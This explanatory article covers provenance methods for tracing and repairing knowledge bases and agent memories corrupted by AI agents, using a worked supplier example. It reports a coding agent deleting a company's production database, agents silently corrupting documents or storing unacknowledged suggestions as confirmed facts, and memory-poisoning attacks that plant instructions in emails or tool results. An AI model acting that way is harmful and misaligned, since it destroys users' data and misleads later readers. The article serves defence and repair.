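# Provenance tracking for targeted repair of knowledge bases corrupted by AI agents

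## Why is restoring a backup or deleting the bad record not enough?

A knowledge base is a persistent store of records that people or programs later read as fact, such as a company wiki, a shared folder of notes, a customer database or the long-term memory of an AI assistant. AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses actions and calls tools, now write to these stores as well as read them. Some of what agents write is wrong, and other agents and people build on it before anyone notices. Provenance is information about which inputs, actors and steps produced a record. With good provenance, an operator can find everything derived from a bad record, take those items out of use and leave the rest of the store alone.

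Agents already commonly write to knowledge bases. In the company wiki Confluence, they create and edit live pages alongside staff. Atlassian's *New agents in Confluence* reports more than 5 million agent invocations a month, though many of these may only read a page, so the number of writes is probably smaller. Agents can also share their own notes. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes memory stores that several agents can use at once, so one agent may build on another's lessons or mistakes.

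A source record comes from outside the store, such as a user's message, a web page or the result of a tool call. A derived record is one that an agent or a person writes from other records, such as a summary, an extracted fact, a profile or an embedding (a list of numbers that lets a search system find text by meaning). The lineage graph has an arrow from each record to every record derived from it. A record's parents are its direct inputs, its ancestors are all the records upstream of it, and its descendants are all the records downstream of it. A lineage closure is a set of records together with all their descendants.

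### The Norda example

Suppose a manufacturer buys parts from a supplier called Norda and ships materials to Norda's branches. On Monday, agent run 17 (a run is one session of an agent's work) goes through a list of suppliers. It stores correct notes on most of them, but it reads a false web page about Norda and stores record r1, "Norda has closed". On Tuesday, another run learns from the official company register that Norda is still trading and has shut only its Leeds branch, and stores this as r2. Later runs use both records.

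| Item | Content | Comes from |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | "Norda has closed" (false) | the web page, through run 17 |
| r2 | "Norda's Leeds branch has closed" (true) | the official register |
| r3 | "Do not ship to Norda Leeds" | r1 or r2; either is enough |
| r4 | "Contract C12 has lapsed" | r1 and r5 together |
| r5 | The contract record: C12 ends if Norda stops trading | the contract |
| r6 | Weekly digest | a model with r1 to r5 all in view |
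| r7 | Norda's supplier card | status from r1; phone number later corrected by a person |
| a1 | An agent cancels an order with Norda | r4 |

Here r1 is the root fault, the record judged bad in itself, from which repair starts. Its lineage closure includes r3, r4, r6 and r7, and r4 led to the cancelled order a1. These items should not all be treated the same way. The shipping instruction r3 is correct and has independent support (evidence that does not pass through any root fault), because the register entry r2 justifies it without r1. The lapsed contract r4 has no such support, because r5 alone does not show that anything lapsed. The digest r6 mixes true and false sentences, and the graph alone does not show which of its five inputs the model used. The supplier card r7 contains a false status and a phone number that someone has just corrected.

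### Error, age and attack

Agents make unintentional errors in routine work. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on real documents from 52 professional fields. Each model had to make an edit and then exactly reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger by expense category and then merging it again. A perfect editor would return the original. After ten such round trips, three of the strongest models of spring 2026 had corrupted about 25% of the content on average, through sparse but severe errors. Newer models have since appeared, and 17 of the 19 lost nothing on Python code, so the 25% figure will not hold everywhere. The damaged documents had no visible sign of the errors, which is worrying for a knowledge base.

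Writing to memory can itself introduce errors. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited the long-term stores of two agent systems for assistant suggestions that the user had never acknowledged. Of the suggestions that reached the store, 86–100% were recorded as confirmed information. A later reader has no reason to doubt such a record because it looks exactly like something the user said.

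An outdated fact was true when an agent stored it. The old and new versions name the same person or firm, so a similarity search can hardly tell them apart. In *StaleBench* (2026), it returned the old version 53% of the time. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of 400 conflict scenarios, found that a model may recognise a memory as outdated and still not act on the new fact. Cases where one change should have overturned other beliefs were especially hard. A stale record can even leave an agent worse off than an empty memory. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tests this with a calendar tool that returns Room B while the stored memory has Room A, so an agent that trusts its memory books the wrong room.

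An attacker can plant content in an agent's memory by hiding a claim or an instruction in a web page, email or document. The agent reads it during ordinary work, and the memory system stores it. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an email that misrepresents where a user wants invoices forwarded. An agent without memory that falls for it may leak one invoice, but an agent that stores the false instruction may leak every later one as well.

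The false page about Norda could be sloppy reporting or planted by a rival, and r1 would look the same either way. But the cause of a bad record does matter for the records that depend on it. Those that rest solely on an error or a planted falsehood never had support, while a record written when a now-outdated fact was still true may remain correct as history.

### Restoring a snapshot

When all the data is lost, a backup is the right remedy. In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours and three months of missing reservations, until the founder confirmed two days later that the data was back. The damage was obvious at once, and PocketOS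 had no reason to distrust the records it wanted back. The age of the backup still mattered. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the founder said the most recent recoverable backup was three months old, and the hosting provider, Railway, had to recover the newer data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway by Abdelwahab, explains that the company keeps offsite copies in case of disaster and now delays all such deletions by 48 hours.

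Silent corruption is different because the store keeps working and people keep adding to it. Suppose the manufacturer takes a backup on Sunday night and finds out about r1 on Friday. Restoring Sunday's snapshot removes r1 and everything built on it, but it also removes the true register entry r2, the corrected phone number, run 17's good notes on other suppliers and everything else people wrote that week. If the discovery had taken three months, the manufacturer would be discarding three months of work, and it might no longer have a snapshot old enough to be clean. The order with Norda stays cancelled in any case, because the snapshot covers only the manufacturer's store.

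Finer-grained rollback reduces the first problem. The data security company Rubrik sells a "rewind" function that uses snapshots to reverse changes an agent made to files, databases and code. Rubrik's Devvret Rishi conceded in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* that bank transfers and other actions outside a company's control are harder to undo. Atlassian and Anthropic both offer version history, which narrows the rollback further, to a single page or memory file. But as with a snapshot, returning the supplier card r7 to a version without the false status also discards the phone number that a person corrected afterwards. The version history of r1 also doesn't cover r4, which is a separate record with its own history.

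### Deleting the bad record

Deleting only r1 removes no correct records, but it leaves r4, r6, r7 and a1 unchanged. An agent that looks up contract C12 still finds it listed as lapsed, the digest still reports the closure, and the supplier card still shows Norda as closed. A text search for the false sentence would find r7 and perhaps r6, but it could easily miss r4, which mentions neither Norda nor a closure.

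Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, call this the cascade update problem, and current memory systems mostly fail to handle it. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), a "forgotten" fact can survive in raw logs, summaries, embeddings, cached prompts, shared memories and stored skills. The effects can also spread outside the store. In the running example of *MemTX* (2026), an agent wrongly believes that a customer is eligible for a refund. Revoking the belief marks the customer's profile as invalid but can't recover a refund that has already been paid.

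Yang and colleagues measured how often later sessions retrieved an original poisoned entry and how often they retrieved copies derived from it, in five open-source memory systems (A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora). They built 93 sequences of 3 to 35 office, travel, banking or messaging tasks, added one attack text to one tool result in the first session, and let ordinary work continue. They identified the original poisoned entries by comparing the memory before and after that session. They counted any other entry that came to contain the attack text in a later session as a derived copy. For each later session that retrieved poisoned material, they recorded whether it had retrieved original entries or derived copies. They ran the test with ordinary attack texts and again with texts that a second model had tuned to each memory system.

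| Poisoned material in the retrieved memories | Ordinary attack text | Tuned attack text |
|---|---|---|
| Original entry only | 60–82% | 37–63% |
| Derived copy only | 1–8% | 1–18% |
| Both | 13–32% | 20–53% |

The ranges cover the five systems, and the percentages are shares of the sessions that retrieved any poison. On these numbers, deleting the original is well worth doing, because with ordinary attack texts it was the only poisoned material in most of the affected sessions. But adding the lower two rows for each system shows that a derived copy was present in 18–40% of affected sessions with ordinary texts and in 37–63% with tuned ones. Those sessions would have stayed exposed if someone had deleted only the original after the copies had formed. Deleting it early enough would have stopped some copies from forming.

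The shares of derived material are probably too low for a store like the manufacturer's. The experiment used a language model as a judge to look for entries that preserved the attack text or part of its meaning. A conclusion such as r4, which follows from the false claim without repeating it, probably would not be counted. The benchmark also leaves retrieved memories out of the session transcript it sends for storage, to stop old entries from being copied back in. An agent that writes a weekly digest, by contrast, reads old records in order to write a new one from them.

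### Deleting everything the bad run wrote

An audit log is an append-only list of who read, wrote or did what, and when. The log in Anthropic's memory stores shows which agent and session a memory came from, so a developer might be tempted to try another remedy, finding the run that wrote r1 and deleting all its output.

Deleting everything run 17 wrote would remove the correct notes on the other suppliers. This loss of good records during the removal of bad ones is called collateral deletion. It would also leave the bad records r4, r6 and r7 in place, because other runs wrote them. In the MemoryDojo experiment, purging the poisoned session's output would have missed every derived copy, since these by definition arose in later sessions.

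Extending the deletion to everything written by runs that read r1 does remove r4, r6 and r7. It also removes r3, which was correct, and anything else those runs wrote, perhaps on matters unrelated to Norda. A list of which runs wrote and read each record is too coarse. Repair requires knowing which inputs went into each record and, for a case like r3, whether one input would have been enough without the other.

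### What a repair has to achieve

Each of these shortcuts fails on at least one of three aims: remove the bad, keep the good, and prevent recurrence.

Removing the bad means that no affected record stays in use. An affected record that stays in use is a leak. For example, r4 is a leak if someone deletes only r1. A system can withdraw a record without erasing it, which means it stops retrieving the record. It can also quarantine the record, which means withdrawing it but keeping it for review or audit. Quarantine is safer while it is still unclear what depends on what. Withdrawing records does not reverse a1, which cancelled an order. That requires a compensating action, a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone. In this case, the compensating action is to place the order again.

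Keeping the good means keeping r2, r5, the phone number on r7, the notes on other suppliers, and r3, which is true even though it descends from the root fault. This aim conflicts with the first. A method can avoid all leaks by emptying the store, or all collateral deletion by leaving it untouched, so reporting only one of the two scores proves very little. *PACMI* (2026) tests both. Each of its 100 cases contains a chain in which one memory supports a second and a third uses the second, so new evidence against the first should invalidate the other two. Each case also contains three memories that a method would lose if it deleted too much: a related one that is still valid, one that only sounds similar, and an unrelated one.

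The error can return in two ways. The false web page is still online, so the next run that checks suppliers may read it and store r1 again, even after a flawless clean-up. A leak inside the store can also bring the error back. In MemoryDojo, an agent could retrieve a planted instruction, act on it and then write the new session to memory, which created another poisoned entry. Similarly, if an operator rebuilds the digest r6 by replay (running the past step again on the repaired data) while r4 is still in that data, the new digest may again include the false claim that the contract has lapsed. The repair therefore has to withdraw r4 before anyone rebuilds r6, and leave a lasting note that someone has checked the web page's claim about Norda and found it false.

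## What do why-, where- and how-provenance record?

Whether r3 can stay depends on whether r2 would have been enough without r1. In the early 2000s, database researchers worked out how to answer this kind of question for records that a query computes from tables. Because a query is an exact instruction for selecting and combining rows, usually written in SQL, a program can calculate which rows each result needed.

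Part of the Norda store fits in three small tables. Row s1 is new here and holds a person's correction of the phone number. Every contract in the Contracts table ends if the supplier stops trading.

| Row | Table | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Closures | supplier: Norda; site: all; status: closed |
| r2 | Closures | supplier: Norda; site: Leeds; status: closed |
| r5 | Contracts | contract: C12; supplier: Norda |
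| s1 | Suppliers | supplier: Norda; phone: 0113 496 0142 |

Three queries produce three of the derived records:

- The Leeds no-ship list contains every supplier in Closures whose site is "Leeds" or "all". Its only row, Norda, is r3.
- The list of lapsed contracts contains every contract whose supplier has a Closures row with the site "all". Its only row, C12, is r4.
- A supplier card combines a row of Suppliers with the same supplier's "all" row in Closures, and gives the name, phone number and status. Norda's card is r7.

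### Lineage and why-provenance

*Tracing the lineage of view data in a warehousing environment* (Cui, Widom and Wiener, 2000) defines the lineage of an output row as the set of source rows that produced it. The lineage of r3 is {r1, r2}, and the lineage of r4 is {r1, r5}. An operator who has only these sets can delete every output whose lineage contains the bad row, r1, which removes both r3 and r4. The sets don't show that r2 alone is enough to produce r3, while r5 alone is not enough to produce r4.

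Even two rows with exactly the same lineage can need different treatment. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, gave an example with two output rows that both have the lineage {x, y}. The query can produce one of them from x alone and the other from y alone. If x turns out to be bad, the first row should go and the second should stay. (Green and colleagues call the flat set "why-provenance", but most later work uses that name for the richer notion below.)

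*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced why-provenance, which separates the different ways of reaching a result. It uses the idea of a witness, which is any part of the database sufficient for the query to produce the output row. Of the 16 subsets of the four rows above, 12 are witnesses for r3 because they contain r1, r2 or both. Only four are witnesses for r4, because they must contain both r1 and r5.

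Most witnesses include irrelevant rows, and the number of witnesses can grow exponentially with the size of the database. Why-provenance therefore keeps only the witness basis, which is the set of witnesses constructed when the query runs. The witness basis is {{r1}, {r2}} for r3 and {{r1, r5}} for r4. Every other witness contains one from the basis, so leaving the others out loses no information.

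The witness basis can still contain witnesses that are larger than necessary if the query has a redundant step. Suppose the no-ship query also pairs each Closures row with every Closures row for the same supplier. This step never changes the list, but the witness basis of r3 becomes {{r1}, {r2}, {r1, r2}}. The minimal witness basis drops any witness that contains a smaller one, leaving {{r1}, {r2}}. Equivalent queries, which return the same result on every database, always have the same minimal witness basis (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009, *Provenance in Databases*).

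In a repair, an output row survives exactly when at least one of its minimal witnesses contains no bad row. If r1 is deleted, r3 still has the witness {r2}, but r4 has no witness left. Unlike minimal witnesses, lineage can grow when a query contains a redundant step. *Default-all is dangerous!* (Gatterbauer, Meliou and Suciu, 2011) gives an example in which such a step enlarges a row's lineage from one input to two. If the extra input were bad, deletion by lineage would remove the row even though the row never needed that input.

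### Where-provenance

The supplier card r7 has one minimal witness, {r1, s1}. The card fails the survival test, so an operator has to delete all of it, including the correct phone number. Where-provenance is finer because it records, for each value, the set of source cells (single columns of single rows) from which the query copied it. The card's status comes from the status cell of r1 and its phone number comes from the phone cell of s1, so an operator can clear the status and keep the phone number.

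A repair tool that only follows copies can miss rows that need repair. The only value in r4 is "C12", which the query copied from r5. No cell of r4 comes from r1, but r4 would not exist without r1. The tool would therefore fix the status on the card and leave the contract listed as lapsed. Cheney and colleagues prove that the source cells of a copied value always lie in rows that belong to the why-provenance, but a row can be part of every witness without supplying any copied value. A repair tool therefore needs why-provenance to find the affected rows and where-provenance to find the affected cells within them.

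Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. The name "Norda" on the card appears in both s1 and r1, and an SQL query can take it from either table with the same visible result. If it takes the name from r1, the name looks suspect as soon as r1 does. DBNotes, a system that carries users' comments along with copied data, addressed this dependence with an option called "default-all", which collects the source cells from every equivalent version of the query.

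Gatterbauer and colleagues argue that this remedy is worse than the problem. In their example, a woman in Tokyo looks up a brand of milk in a community database after the Fukushima accident. One user has measured dangerous levels of caesium in the milk. Another has found only traces in a brand of bottled water. Both rows contain the word "Cesium-137", and an equivalent version of her query links rows with equal values. Default-all therefore attaches the reassuring comment about the water to the milk, so she drinks the milk.

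The same thing could happen with r1 and r2, which both have the status "closed". Under default-all, an operator who marks the status in r1 as false would also mark values that a query had copied from r2, even though r2 is correct. Gatterbauer and colleagues propose keeping only source cells in the rows of minimal witnesses. This also gives the same answer for every equivalent query, and it leaves out the comment about the water.

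### How-provenance and the deletion property

Green and colleagues recorded how-provenance by attaching a formula to each output row. Each source row gets a variable, which can be the row's name. Their method adds two rows' formulas when the query can use either row, and multiplies them when the query has to combine both. The number 0 stands for an absent row and 1 for a row that is always available. The resulting formulas are polynomials.

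| Output | Lineage | Minimal witness basis | How-provenance | After setting r1 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r3, Leeds no-ship list | {r1, r2} | {{r1}, {r2}} | r1 + r2 | r2, so it stays |
| r4, lapsed contract | {r1, r5} | {{r1, r5}} | r1 × r5 | 0, so it goes |
| r7, supplier card | {r1, s1} | {{r1, s1}} | r1 × s1 | 0, so the row goes |

The polynomials also record details that sets omit. In the example with the inputs x and y, the two rows with equal lineage have the polynomials 2x² + xy and 2y² + xy. The first row has three derivations, two that use x twice and one that uses x and y together. Setting x to 0 makes the first polynomial 0 and reduces the second to 2y².

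Setting the variables of deleted rows to 0 in the old formula gives exactly the formula that the query would produce on the reduced database. This deletion property follows from a theorem of Green and colleagues about queries that select rows, drop columns, join tables, merge tables and rename columns. Replacing all the annotations in a database by a fixed rule gives the same result before or after the query, for every such query, exactly when the rule preserves sums, products, 0 and 1. (Mathematicians call such a rule a homomorphism and this kind of arithmetic a commutative semiring.) Setting r1 to 0 and leaving every other variable alone is such a rule, so an operator who has the formulas can determine, without rerunning any query, what would remain if r1 were deleted.

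The formulas also stay correct for the next repair. Deleting r1 leaves r2 as the formula of r3. If the register entry later proves wrong too, setting r2 to 0 removes r3.

An operator can also trace formulas further back by substitution. Since r1 came from the false web page (w) and r2 from the official register (g), r3 becomes w + g and r4 becomes w × r5. If Tuesday's run had copied r2 from the same web page, r3 would be w + w, and setting w to 0 would remove r3. Two records that agree are independent support only if they trace back to separate original sources.

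The minimal witness basis and the polynomial always agree on what survives, but the polynomial can also answer other questions. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen, 2011) gives the example of access levels, where a sum takes the lower clearance and a product takes the higher. If r1 were secret, r5 confidential and r2 public, anyone could see r3, but r4 would be secret. Trust scores and the number of copies of a row work similarly.

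All this requires the formula to list every derivation. *Revisiting Semiring Provenance for Datalog* (Bourgaux, Bourhis and colleagues, 2022) studies several ways of defining provenance for Datalog, a language of if-then rules that can build on each other's conclusions. Circular rules can give a fact infinitely many derivations, so some Datalog engines store only the shortest one. The paper shows that this breaks the deletion property. In its example, a conclusion follows from A in one step and from C in two. An engine that keeps only the shortest derivation records the formula as A. Deleting A then makes the formula 0, although C still supports the conclusion.

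An agent could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it writes "Do not ship to Norda Leeds" and cites only r1, because one reason was enough at the time. The citation is accurate, but a later repair that removes r1 would also delete the instruction, even though r2 still supports it.

### Aborting a past transaction

The queries so far only read data, but an agent also overwrites it. Once the agent has changed "active" to "lapsed", the table no longer contains the old value. *Equivalence-Invariant Algebraic Provenance for Hyperplane Update Queries* (Bourhis, Deutch and Moskovitch, 2020) extended the algebra to updates. Its method assigns a variable to each row and each transaction (a group of changes that belong together). It covers hyperplane updates, which insert a row, or delete or modify rows chosen by comparing single columns with fixed values.

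Suppose the Contracts table has a status column, and the status in row r5 is "active". Transaction T then sets the status to "lapsed" for every contract with Norda. The provenance system keeps a formula for each version of the row. For yes-or-no questions, the formulas' various kinds of addition become "or", multiplication becomes "and", and subtraction becomes "and not".

| Version of the row | Formula | T went ahead | T aborted |
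|---|---|---|---|
| C12, active | r5 and not T | absent | present |
| C12, lapsed | r5 and T | present | absent |

Setting T to false aborts the transaction in the formula and restores the overwritten value. Later transactions add to the same formulas, so the calculation includes what they would have done to the repaired data. In an example from Bourhis and colleagues, a shop's first transaction moves a children's mountain bike out of the category "Sport". A second transaction cuts the price of everything in "Sport" to $50, but the bike stays at $120 because it is no longer in that category. If an analyst aborts the first transaction, the formulas put the bike in "Sport" at $50, and nobody has to rerun the second transaction.

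Such formulas can grow exponentially if they are written out naively, even when the updates just keep turning two rows into each other. Bourhis and colleagues found an equivalent form that grows only in proportion to the size of the database and the number of updates, and a system can build it while the updates run.

Giving each write its own variable avoids deleting run 17's correct notes along with its corrupted ones, which would happen again if the whole run shared a single variable.

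A more serious limit for agents is that the formula takes every later command as given. Transaction T named Norda directly, so nothing in its formula connects it to r1. An update that looked up closed suppliers in the Closures table would have shown the connection, but the hyperplane class does not allow queries inside an update's condition. Even a richer class would not cover an agent that reads r1, reasons about it and then decides to issue T. Setting r1 to false would still leave T in force. Someone has to record separately that the agent's decision relied on r1.

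### Absent rows and totals

When formulas contain only sums and products, setting a variable to 0 can remove rows from a query's result but can't add any, and some repairs should add rows. Suppose a query lists active suppliers, meaning every supplier without an "all" row in Closures. Norda is missing from the list because of r1, so deleting r1 should restore it. But a missing row has no formula in which to set r1 to 0.

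A formula with "not" solves this case. Norda belongs on the list if "s1 and not r1" is true, so withdrawing r1 puts it back. The general form of "and not" is a kind of subtraction called monus. *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) defines x monus y as the smallest amount that, added to y, gives at least x. In ordinary counting, 5 monus 3 is 2, and 3 monus 5 is 0.

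Under this definition, monus on provenance polynomials subtracts only matching terms. Since s1 and r1 do not match, s1 monus r1 is just s1. The result omits r1, so a reader could wrongly conclude that Norda was on the list all along. Formulas with "and", "or" and "not" keep the dependence on r1, so a store whose queries check for missing rows should use those.

*On the Limitations of Provenance for Queries With Difference*, also by Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), proves that however provenance is extended to subtraction, certain equivalences that hold for ordinary tables fail for some kinds of annotation. Two queries that always return the same rows may therefore have different provenance. Sen and colleagues still consider monus a practical basis. They used the proof checker Lean to verify its properties for 12 kinds of annotation, and in the process corrected several errors in earlier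 papers, including the claim that multiplication always distributes over monus for provenance polynomials.

Totals raise another problem, because deleting an input should usually change the value but leave the row in place. In *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, Amsterdamer and colleagues use the example of a department with three salaries, 20, 10 and 15. If each row has only one formula, the database needs a separate row for every possible total, such as 45 if all three people remain and 30 if the third leaves. Three employees require seven rows, and each further employee roughly doubles the number. Amsterdamer and colleagues instead attach provenance to the values. The total becomes p1⊗20 + p2⊗10 + p3⊗15, where each variable indicates whether its salary counts. Setting p3 to 0 removes the third salary and changes the total from 45 to 30.

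Conditions on totals are harder, since withdrawing a record can make them either true or false. If the manufacturer flags every supplier with at least two closure reports, the flag on Norda depends on "r1 and r2", and withdrawing r1 removes it. If it flags suppliers with exactly one report for a second check, withdrawing r1 creates a flag. Sen and colleagues give such conditions a formula by going through the possible combinations of remaining rows. They also found faster methods for many conditions on counts, sums, minima and maxima. They built these into ProvSQL, a provenance system that runs on top of an ordinary database and could previously only record such comparisons as unevaluated expressions.

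### Records that no query produced

Every definition so far starts from a known query. The plus sign in r1 + r2 comes from the word "or" in the no-ship query, and the multiplication sign in r1 × r5 comes from matching contracts with closures. The weekly digest r6, which a language model wrote, has no such query, so nothing shows whether all five inputs were needed jointly or fewer would have been enough.

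Guessing the formula leads to one of two errors, because different sentences in the digest depend on different inputs. If the operator multiplies all five inputs, setting r1 to 0 deletes the whole digest, including its true sentences. If the operator adds them, the digest survives with the false sentence still in it.

Reconstructing provenance afterwards is also difficult. Cheney and colleagues distinguish eager systems, which carry provenance along while a query runs, from lazy ones, which reconstruct it on demand from the source data, the output and the query. The lazy approach adds no work at the time of writing, but it fails once the source data is gone. Web pages can change within hours, so an agent's sources may well be gone by the time anyone looks. *Lineage tracing for general data warehouse transformations* (Cui and Widom, 2003) extends lineage tracing to processing steps whose inner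 workings are unknown. But if nothing is known about a step, the only safe lineage is all of its inputs, which for r6 means all five records.

An operator could in principle look for witnesses by giving the model different subsets of its inputs and checking which ones still lead to the same statement. The number of subsets doubles with each added input, from 32 for five inputs to more than a million for 20. The model may also word its answer differently each time, so someone has to judge whether two texts make the same claim.

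Even the simple formula for r3 depends on the rule the agent applied after reading r1 and r2, which it might not store. If the rule was to stop shipping when either record showed a closure, the formula is r1 + r2. If both records had to show a closure, the formula is r1 × r2, and r3 has to be removed along with r1. The agent's plain-English instruction, "Do not ship to Norda Leeds", is the same under both rules, so it can't be used to determine which formula is correct.

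## Which records must be withdrawn with a bad one, and which can stay?

Once an operator knows that r1 is false, they can set r1 to 0 in every formula to see which query results survive. A program can reach the same answer by following the lineage graph forward from r1, without writing out any formulas. Database researchers call this deletion propagation.

### Following the graph forward

Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues (2012), in *Putting Lipstick on Pig*, define the procedure precisely. Their system, Lipstick, tracks provenance through workflows, which are chains of processing steps that pass data to one another. The nodes in its graph can carry the symbols used in the provenance formulas. A "+" node needs any one of its inputs, while a "×" or "⊗" node needs all of them. To delete a record, the program does the following:

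1. Remove the record's node and every edge attached to it.
2. Remove every node that has now lost all its incoming edges, and every × or ⊗ node that has lost at least one.
3. Repeat step 2 until no further node qualifies.

On the Norda graph, the procedure stops after three rounds of removals.

| Item | Needs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| r1, "Norda has closed" | nothing in the store | goes in round 1, as the root fault |
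| r4, lapsed contract | r1 and r5 | goes in round 2 |
| r7, supplier card | r1 and s1 | goes in round 2, but s1 still holds the phone number for a new card |
| a1, cancelled order | r4 | goes in round 3, having lost its only input |
| r3, "Do not ship to Norda Leeds" | r1 or r2 | stays, because r2 is enough |
| r6, weekly digest | an unknown mix of r1 to r5 | stays, with the false sentence still in it |

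Removing the node for a1 only shows that the cancellation no longer has a reason behind it.

The digest r6 is a leak because of how Lipstick treats steps whose inner workings it can't see. It gives each such step a node labelled with the function's name and an edge from every input. Because the label is neither × nor ⊗, the node stays until all its inputs have been deleted. The same thing happens in the paper's own example, where a car dealer with two Honda Civics in stock bids $20,000 for a customer's order. Deleting one Civic lowers the stock count to one but leaves the bid in place. The dealer would still have made a bid, but an opaque function calculated the amount from the old count and might have set a different price for one car. Amsterdamer and colleagues warn that the graph left after a deletion may not match any real run.

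The procedure is fast because it visits only the affected part of the graph. In Lipstick's tests, most deletions took less than a millisecond, and none took more than 13 milliseconds. Detailed edges also reduce the number of records that a bad one puts in doubt. In a simulation with 20,000 cars, each sale depended on an average of about 415 cars. If the system had treated every step as opaque, each sale would have depended on all 20,000, so one bad car record would have cast doubt on every sale.

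### Two notes that cite each other

Instead of checking edges, a program can store a count of each record's derivations and withdraw the record when the count reaches zero. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) introduced this method for stored query results. In its example, a network of links, point a reaches c in two steps through either b or d, but reaches e only through b. Deleting the link from a to b lowers the count for each result by one. The result that a reaches c still has a count of one and stays, while the result that a reaches e drops to zero and is withdrawn. For queries without circular rules, the method changes exactly the results that need to change.

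It fails when records support each other in a circle. Suppose an agent reads r1 and writes note n1, "Norda cannot fill new orders". A second agent reads n1 and writes n2, "Norda is out of business". The first agent later finds n2, takes it as confirmation and adds it to n1 as a second source.

| Note | Sources | Count before | Count after deleting r1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | r1 or n2 | 2 | 1 |
| n2 | n1 | 1 | 1 |

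Neither count reaches zero, so both false notes stay, each with the other as its only support. The Lipstick procedure would also keep them, since n1 still has one incoming edge, but Amsterdamer and colleagues allow only graphs without circles. Motik (2015), in *Incremental Materialisation and its Relationship to Stream Reasoning*, gives a longer example in which the last conclusion in a chain supports the first. Every conclusion survives even after someone deletes both facts that started the chain. Counting whole chains of reasoning instead of immediate sources doesn't help, because a circle makes the count infinite.

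A store can prevent such circles by creating a new version with every edit and making every citation point to a particular version, so that no version can depend on a later one. The first version of n1 then comes from r1, n2 comes from that version, and the second version of n1 comes from r1 or n2. Deleting r1 removes all three under the ordinary forward procedure. Circles can still form if citations name only the page or record, as an ordinary wiki link does.

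### Support that reaches a root

Artificial intelligence researchers had run into the problem of circular support by the 1970s. *A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a program that records the reasons for each belief of a reasoning system and updates the beliefs when the reasons change. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) sets out the program's rules. Each reason has a list of beliefs that must be present, a list of beliefs that must be absent, and a conclusion. The program accepts a belief only if a chain of valid reasons leads to it from premises, which are beliefs accepted without further support. The chain cannot pass through the belief itself.

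Under this rule, n1 and n2 are both withdrawn, because once r1 is gone the only argument for each depends on the other. The list of absent beliefs serves the same purpose as "not" in the earlier formula for active suppliers. But reasons that require something to be absent can leave more than one acceptable result. Suppose the instruction in one note is to keep spare parts in Leeds unless they are in York, and the instruction in another is the reverse. Either note can be accepted without the other. Doyle's program is designed to keep its beliefs close to the previous ones in such cases.

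de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, stores more information so that later checks are easier. Each belief has a label listing the smallest sets of starting assumptions from which it follows. If the source rows are the assumptions, the labels of r3 and r4 are the same as their minimal witness bases, and the same test decides whether a record survives. The label of n1 is just {{r1}}. Going through n2 leads back to r1 and adds nothing, so the circle disappears from the label. The disadvantage is size, because n assumptions can form up to 2ⁿ different sets.

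Gupta and colleagues dealt with circles in databases by a different method, called delete-and-rederive, or DRed. It has three steps:

1. Delete everything with any derivation that depends on the deleted record. In the Norda store this removes n1, n2, r3, r4 and r7.
2. Restore each deleted record that still follows from what is left. The instruction r3 comes back because r2 remains. Neither note comes back, because the other is no longer there to support it.
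3. Add whatever follows from the restored records. If n1 had also cited a genuine notice from a liquidator, step 2 would have restored n1 and step 3 would have restored n2.

A database can carry out step 2 by rerunning its queries, which finds r2's support for r3 even if nobody recorded it. A store written by agents usually has no such queries, so it can restore r3 only if someone recorded r2 as a sufficient reason.

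DRed can do a lot of unnecessary work because it deletes some records and then restores them. Hu, Motik and Horrocks (2017), in *Optimised Maintenance of Datalog Materialisations*, reduced this work by keeping two counts for each fact, one for derivations by rules that can form a circle and one for all others. A fact whose second count is above zero never needs deleting. In the Norda store, r3 would stay in place throughout. On a benchmark with 255 million starting facts, deleting 1,000 of them took about 20 minutes with DRed and three minutes with the version that keeps counts. Motik, Nenov and colleagues had already proposed, in *Incremental Update of Datalog Materialisation*, looking for other derivations before deleting anything. When Hu and colleagues added a count to that method, the same deletion took about a second.

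Recomputing every conclusion is sometimes faster than updating only the affected ones. In another of Hu and colleagues' tests, DRed took two hours to update the conclusions after 2% of the facts were deleted, while recomputing them all took 68 seconds. Recomputing is an option for a database whose rules are exact and quick to apply, but much less so for a store in which a model wrote the conclusions.

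Both truth maintenance and DRed depend on someone choosing the roots well. The false web page about Norda is as much a root as the official register, and a chain of reasons from it to r4 is not circular. Well-founded support therefore means only that a record traces back to something the operator still accepts.

### Choosing which sources to delete

So far the operator has started from a known root fault, but in practice someone may first notice a wrong conclusion and have to work backwards. Suppose a buyer sees that contract C12 is still in force, although r4 lists it as lapsed. Deleting either r1 or r5 would remove r4, so the operator needs a way to choose between them.

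Database research offers two measures of damage. Source side effects are the source rows deleted to get rid of the wrong answer, and the aim is to delete as few as possible. View side effects are the other answers that disappear along with it. (A view is a table that a query defines.)

*Causes for Query Answers from Databases* (Bertossi and Salimi, 2016) gives an example in which the measures differ. One table lists which authors publish in which journals, and another lists the topics of each journal. A query combines them to list authors with topics, and it wrongly links John to XML. John publishes in two journals that cover XML, so removing the link takes at least two deletions. Deleting John's two author rows also removes his link to the topic "CUBE". Deleting the two XML rows from the journal table also removes Joe's and Tom's links to XML. Both options delete two rows, so their source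 side effects are equal, but the first loses one other answer and the second loses two.

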